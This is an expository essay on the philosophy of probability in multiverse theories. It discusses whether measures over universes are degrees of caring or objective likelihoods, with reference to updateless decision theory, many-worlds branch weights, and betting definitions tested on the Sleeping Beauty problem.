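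Without weights, it is hard to explain why I should expect an orderly future. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) points out that in one possible continuation of my life, purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. If every continuation happens and none is more real or more likely than another, I have no reason to expect that pumpkins won't fall. I would have a reason if the orderly continuations were more real, but nobody could detect that difference. If the far side of my room were less real than the near side, I wouldn't notice when I walked across. On the caring reading, I prepare for a day without falling pumpkins because I care more about how my plans turn out in orderly universes.

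### Can a reasoner ignore the real measure?

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers me an even bet of $10 on result "a". Weighted by measure, my expected gain is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so I should accept. But if I care only about B, I should refuse, because I would lose the bet there. Dai concluded that the measure affects my decision only if my values depend on it.

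Finney answered that a theory on which every universe exists must also explain how likely I am to experience each one, and that measure provides this likelihood. Someone who refuses the bet will therefore probably see result "a" and miss out on $10. Finney compared this person to a gambler in a single universe who always bets on an unlikely outcome because he cares only about what happens if it occurs. The gambler may be rational in a sense, but he will usually lose.

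Dai replied that evolution would eliminate such gamblers if there were only one universe. But if both universes exist, he argued, people who care only about B go on living in B, where they do better than people who planned for A. Finney thought this symmetry failed because each of us is more likely to encounter universes with a high measure. He suggested that if programmers ran one simulated world nine times as often as another, its inhabitants' experiences might plausibly become more likely. Dai answered that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and that he saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about that world. He proposed that all possible universes exist with no objective measure, and that each person's measure is an arbitrary choice of how much to care about each universe.

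Dai was asking what to do, while Finney also wanted to know what he would see. As Dai pointed out, people can care about things they will never see, which is why some write wills. But a reasoner that starts from its own experiences wants to know what to expect, and Dai's proposal replaces expecting an event with preparing for it. Finney's view keeps expectation, but he assumes the link between measure and experience. He also has to explain what it means for me to be more likely to be one of my copies than another if all of them exist. McQueen raised the same question about Müller's chances.

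In 2004, Dai argued that being certain that everything exists need not change anyone's behaviour. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 60 per cent to A being the only universe, 30 per cent to B being the only universe and 10 per cent to both existing with equal weight. It would make the same decisions if it were certain that both exist and gave A a weight of 0.65 and B a weight of 0.35. This works only if the value of each universe adds to the total. A reasoner that would take fewer risks with the only universe than with one of many could decide differently in the two cases.

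Finney doubted that the reasoner could adjust the measure freely, because there might be good philosophical arguments for a particular one. He also found it unclear why a freely chosen measure should change with the evidence according to Bayes' rule.

Updateless decision theory, which Dai links to the caring reading, suggests an answer to the second doubt. In this theory, an agent decides in advance what to do after each possible observation and never changes its weights. The value of a plan to do something after seeing evidence E is

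sum of weight(U) × P(E | U) × value of doing it in U, over all universes U

Bayes' rule multiplies the first two factors. After the ten sunrises in the earlier example, a plan for the next morning should therefore give the ordinary universe about 91 times as much weight as the coin-toss universe. The agent still cares about people in the coin-toss universe who did not see ten sunrises, but this plan cannot affect them. The theory departs from Bayes' rule when what the agent does after one observation affects what happens after another, perhaps because someone predicted the agent's choice.

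### Does the caring reading allow wishful thinking?

One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, if the weights are up to him, he shouldn't give all the weight to universes where everything works out. He would rather do that than favor simple universes, where horrible things can happen to him.

Wanting something to happen is different from ignoring the universes where it doesn't. Someone who wants to survive until tomorrow has a reason to avoid being hit by a bus, but they would lose that reason if they gave no weight to universes in which they die. Similarly, suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $500,000. With ordinary weights, a buyer should expect to lose 50 cents on average. A buyer who gives weight only to universes where the ticket wins should expect to gain $499,999.

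Dai replied that the reader presumably does not have such a prior, because he also cares about universes where things go badly and wants to improve them. The reader answered that there are infinitely many universes where he wins without trying, and others where success depends on how much of his skin he covers in red body paint, so he saw no reason to pay special attention to the simple ones. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were given a conclusive argument that all possible universes are real. Dai suggested that if the reader's behaviour would hardly change, he already cares more about simple universes. The reader called this a good point.

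This test does not show that caring explains the behaviour. Someone who believes in a single universe also keeps their savings, because they expect to lose. A commenter on Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) expects the sun to rise because he finds the principles behind induction intuitive, and says this is different from caring more about universes with sunrises. Dai's reply also contains no argument against someone who really cares only about the universes where they win.

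A commenter on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* objects that people could defend almost any belief this way. Someone who believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter can say that everything possible happens somewhere, and that they care most about their copies in solar systems with teapots. If a probe then finds no teapot, they can say they never predicted one and were only preparing for the case that mattered most to them. A defender of the caring reading admits there is no objective difference between caring most about those copies and caring more about simple universes.

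People may not care about simplicity as much as the universal prior requires. The same post describes a hypothetical universe in which a voice from the sky tells everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist equally. If including the voice added 100 bits to the program, someone who cared in proportion to the universal prior would give that universe 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the same universe without the voice, and would hardly plan for it. The post's author says he would still give it substantial weight. The commenter who defended the caring reading replied that the universal prior can represent equal concern for every infinite string of bits. But this counts bits that the machine never reads, and it is hard to see why those bits should make a universe more important.

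### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics have developed a version of the caring reading, in which weights measure how much a reasoner cares about each universe, that takes the weights from physics. The many-worlds interpretation gives each branch a number that physicists normally treat as a probability. Hilary Greaves argues in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that a rational person should care about her future branches in proportion to these numbers, which would rule out caring only about the branches where she wins a lottery.

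In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), Huw Price approves of treating the agent as choosing for all the branches together, but he denies that she must maximise the weighted sum of what happens in them. For example, she might give priority to the branches where her successors are worst off.

Adrian Kent raises another problem in *One world versus many* (2009). Physicists also need weights when they test a theory, because some branches contain experimental records that would mislead anyone who relied on them. Even if I should care less about my successors in those branches, that doesn't mean I should disregard what they observe. Kent objects to stipulating whose observations count. The same problem arises for weights on whole universes, because these have to determine both what my experiences are evidence for and what I should do. A defender of updateless decision theory could answer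 that evidence matters only through its effect on plans, but a reasoner that wants to know what exists may not accept this.

### Probabilities as betting odds

Matolcsi wants to be able to say that the friend who expects Bigfoot in the next room is wrong. He doubts that any formal prior can define probability satisfactorily, partly because of simulations and the choice of machine, so he considers defining it through bets. If I would bet on rain at odds implying a 30 per cent chance but not a 40 per cent chance, my probability lies between them, at the point where I would be equally willing to bet either way. Matolcsi thinks even anticipation is a kind of bet, because time spent thinking about an event's consequences is wasted if the event doesn't happen.

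Money is often a poor stake. Suppose I would rather have $1 if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years than $10 if there is. This preference does not show that I think hyperinflation is unlikely, because the $10 would buy almost nothing.

Bets on experiences avoid this difficulty but lead to others, as the Sleeping Beauty problem shows. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some answer 1/2 because the coin is fair. Others answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

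Suppose that each time she wakes, Beauty can take a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she gains $2 after heads and loses $1 twice after tails. Her average gain is zero, so she is indifferent to the bet at these odds, which correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

Now suppose she bets for chocolate. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two bets. The first gives her a piece if the coin landed heads, and the second gives her a piece if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p that makes the two bets equally good. If eating two pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, this probability is again 1/3.

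But she might think that repeating an identical experience adds nothing. Then all that matters is whether she eats chocolate at least once. If she bets on heads, the chance of this is 1/2. If she bets on the random number, the chance is p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² after tails. The choices are equally good when

p/2 + (2p − p²)/2 = 1/2

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Someone who thinks the second piece adds some value, but less than the first, would get an answer between 1/3 and 0.382. If the researchers used the same random number for both wakings, someone who thought repetition added nothing would get 1/2. The "probability of heads" therefore depends on how Beauty values repeated experiences and on when the researchers draw the random numbers.

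One of Matolcsi's readers objects that no human could have exactly the same experience twice, because quantum mechanics does not allow perfect copies of an unknown physical state. If the two experiences differ slightly, both pieces of chocolate should count. This may settle Beauty's case, but a computer can run the same program twice, so the problem remains for simulated minds if they have experiences.

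### When no stake will work

The best stake Matolcsi can think of is a planet of happy people so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. Its value does not depend on prices, so it works for bets about hyperinflation. Beauty's answer is again 1/3, because a second happy planet is worth as much as the first.

A bet measures probability only if the stake is worth the same whatever the answer is. The planet doesn't meet this condition when the question is what kind of universe I am in. If I bet on being in a simulation, the planet could appear inside the simulation or in the simulators' universe, and it might not be equally valuable in both. If I bet on how many alien civilisations exist, another happy planet might add less value to a universe that already has many. The answers to these questions can change the value of any stake, not just a planet.

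Matolcsi therefore uses probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, while assuming that he is not in a simulation and that nothing supernatural exists. If someone asks for the probability that we are in a simulation, he asks what decision depends on it, and then wants to choose the action that leads to the best world according to his values. But he admits that he needs a way to weigh the consequences in infinitely many possible worlds, so he still has to explain what the weights mean.

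Several readers thought he gave up on probability too soon. One compared probability to truth, which people can reason about successfully even if they can't define it. When I wonder whether Bigfoot is in the next room, I am guessing about Bigfoot, not about a bet or the output of an ideal prior. Another reader argued that people need reasons for their bets. I refuse to bet on Bigfoot because I expect to lose, and a definition based on my refusal leaves out that expectation. The definition also assumes there is always exactly one point of indifference. Kosoy and Appel's reasoner, with its range of probabilities for rain, might have no such point.

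Another reader proposed betting with imaginary tokens that the bettor wants to collect for their own sake. This avoids the problem with hyperinflation, but Beauty would still have to decide whether to add up the tokens from both wakings.

A reasoner can also keep probabilities and handle the difficult cases through values. Matolcsi's own advice in 2024 was to act as if nobody is simulating us, and one can follow it without denying that a simulation has a probability. He could reply that a probability is no use if no decision depends on it.
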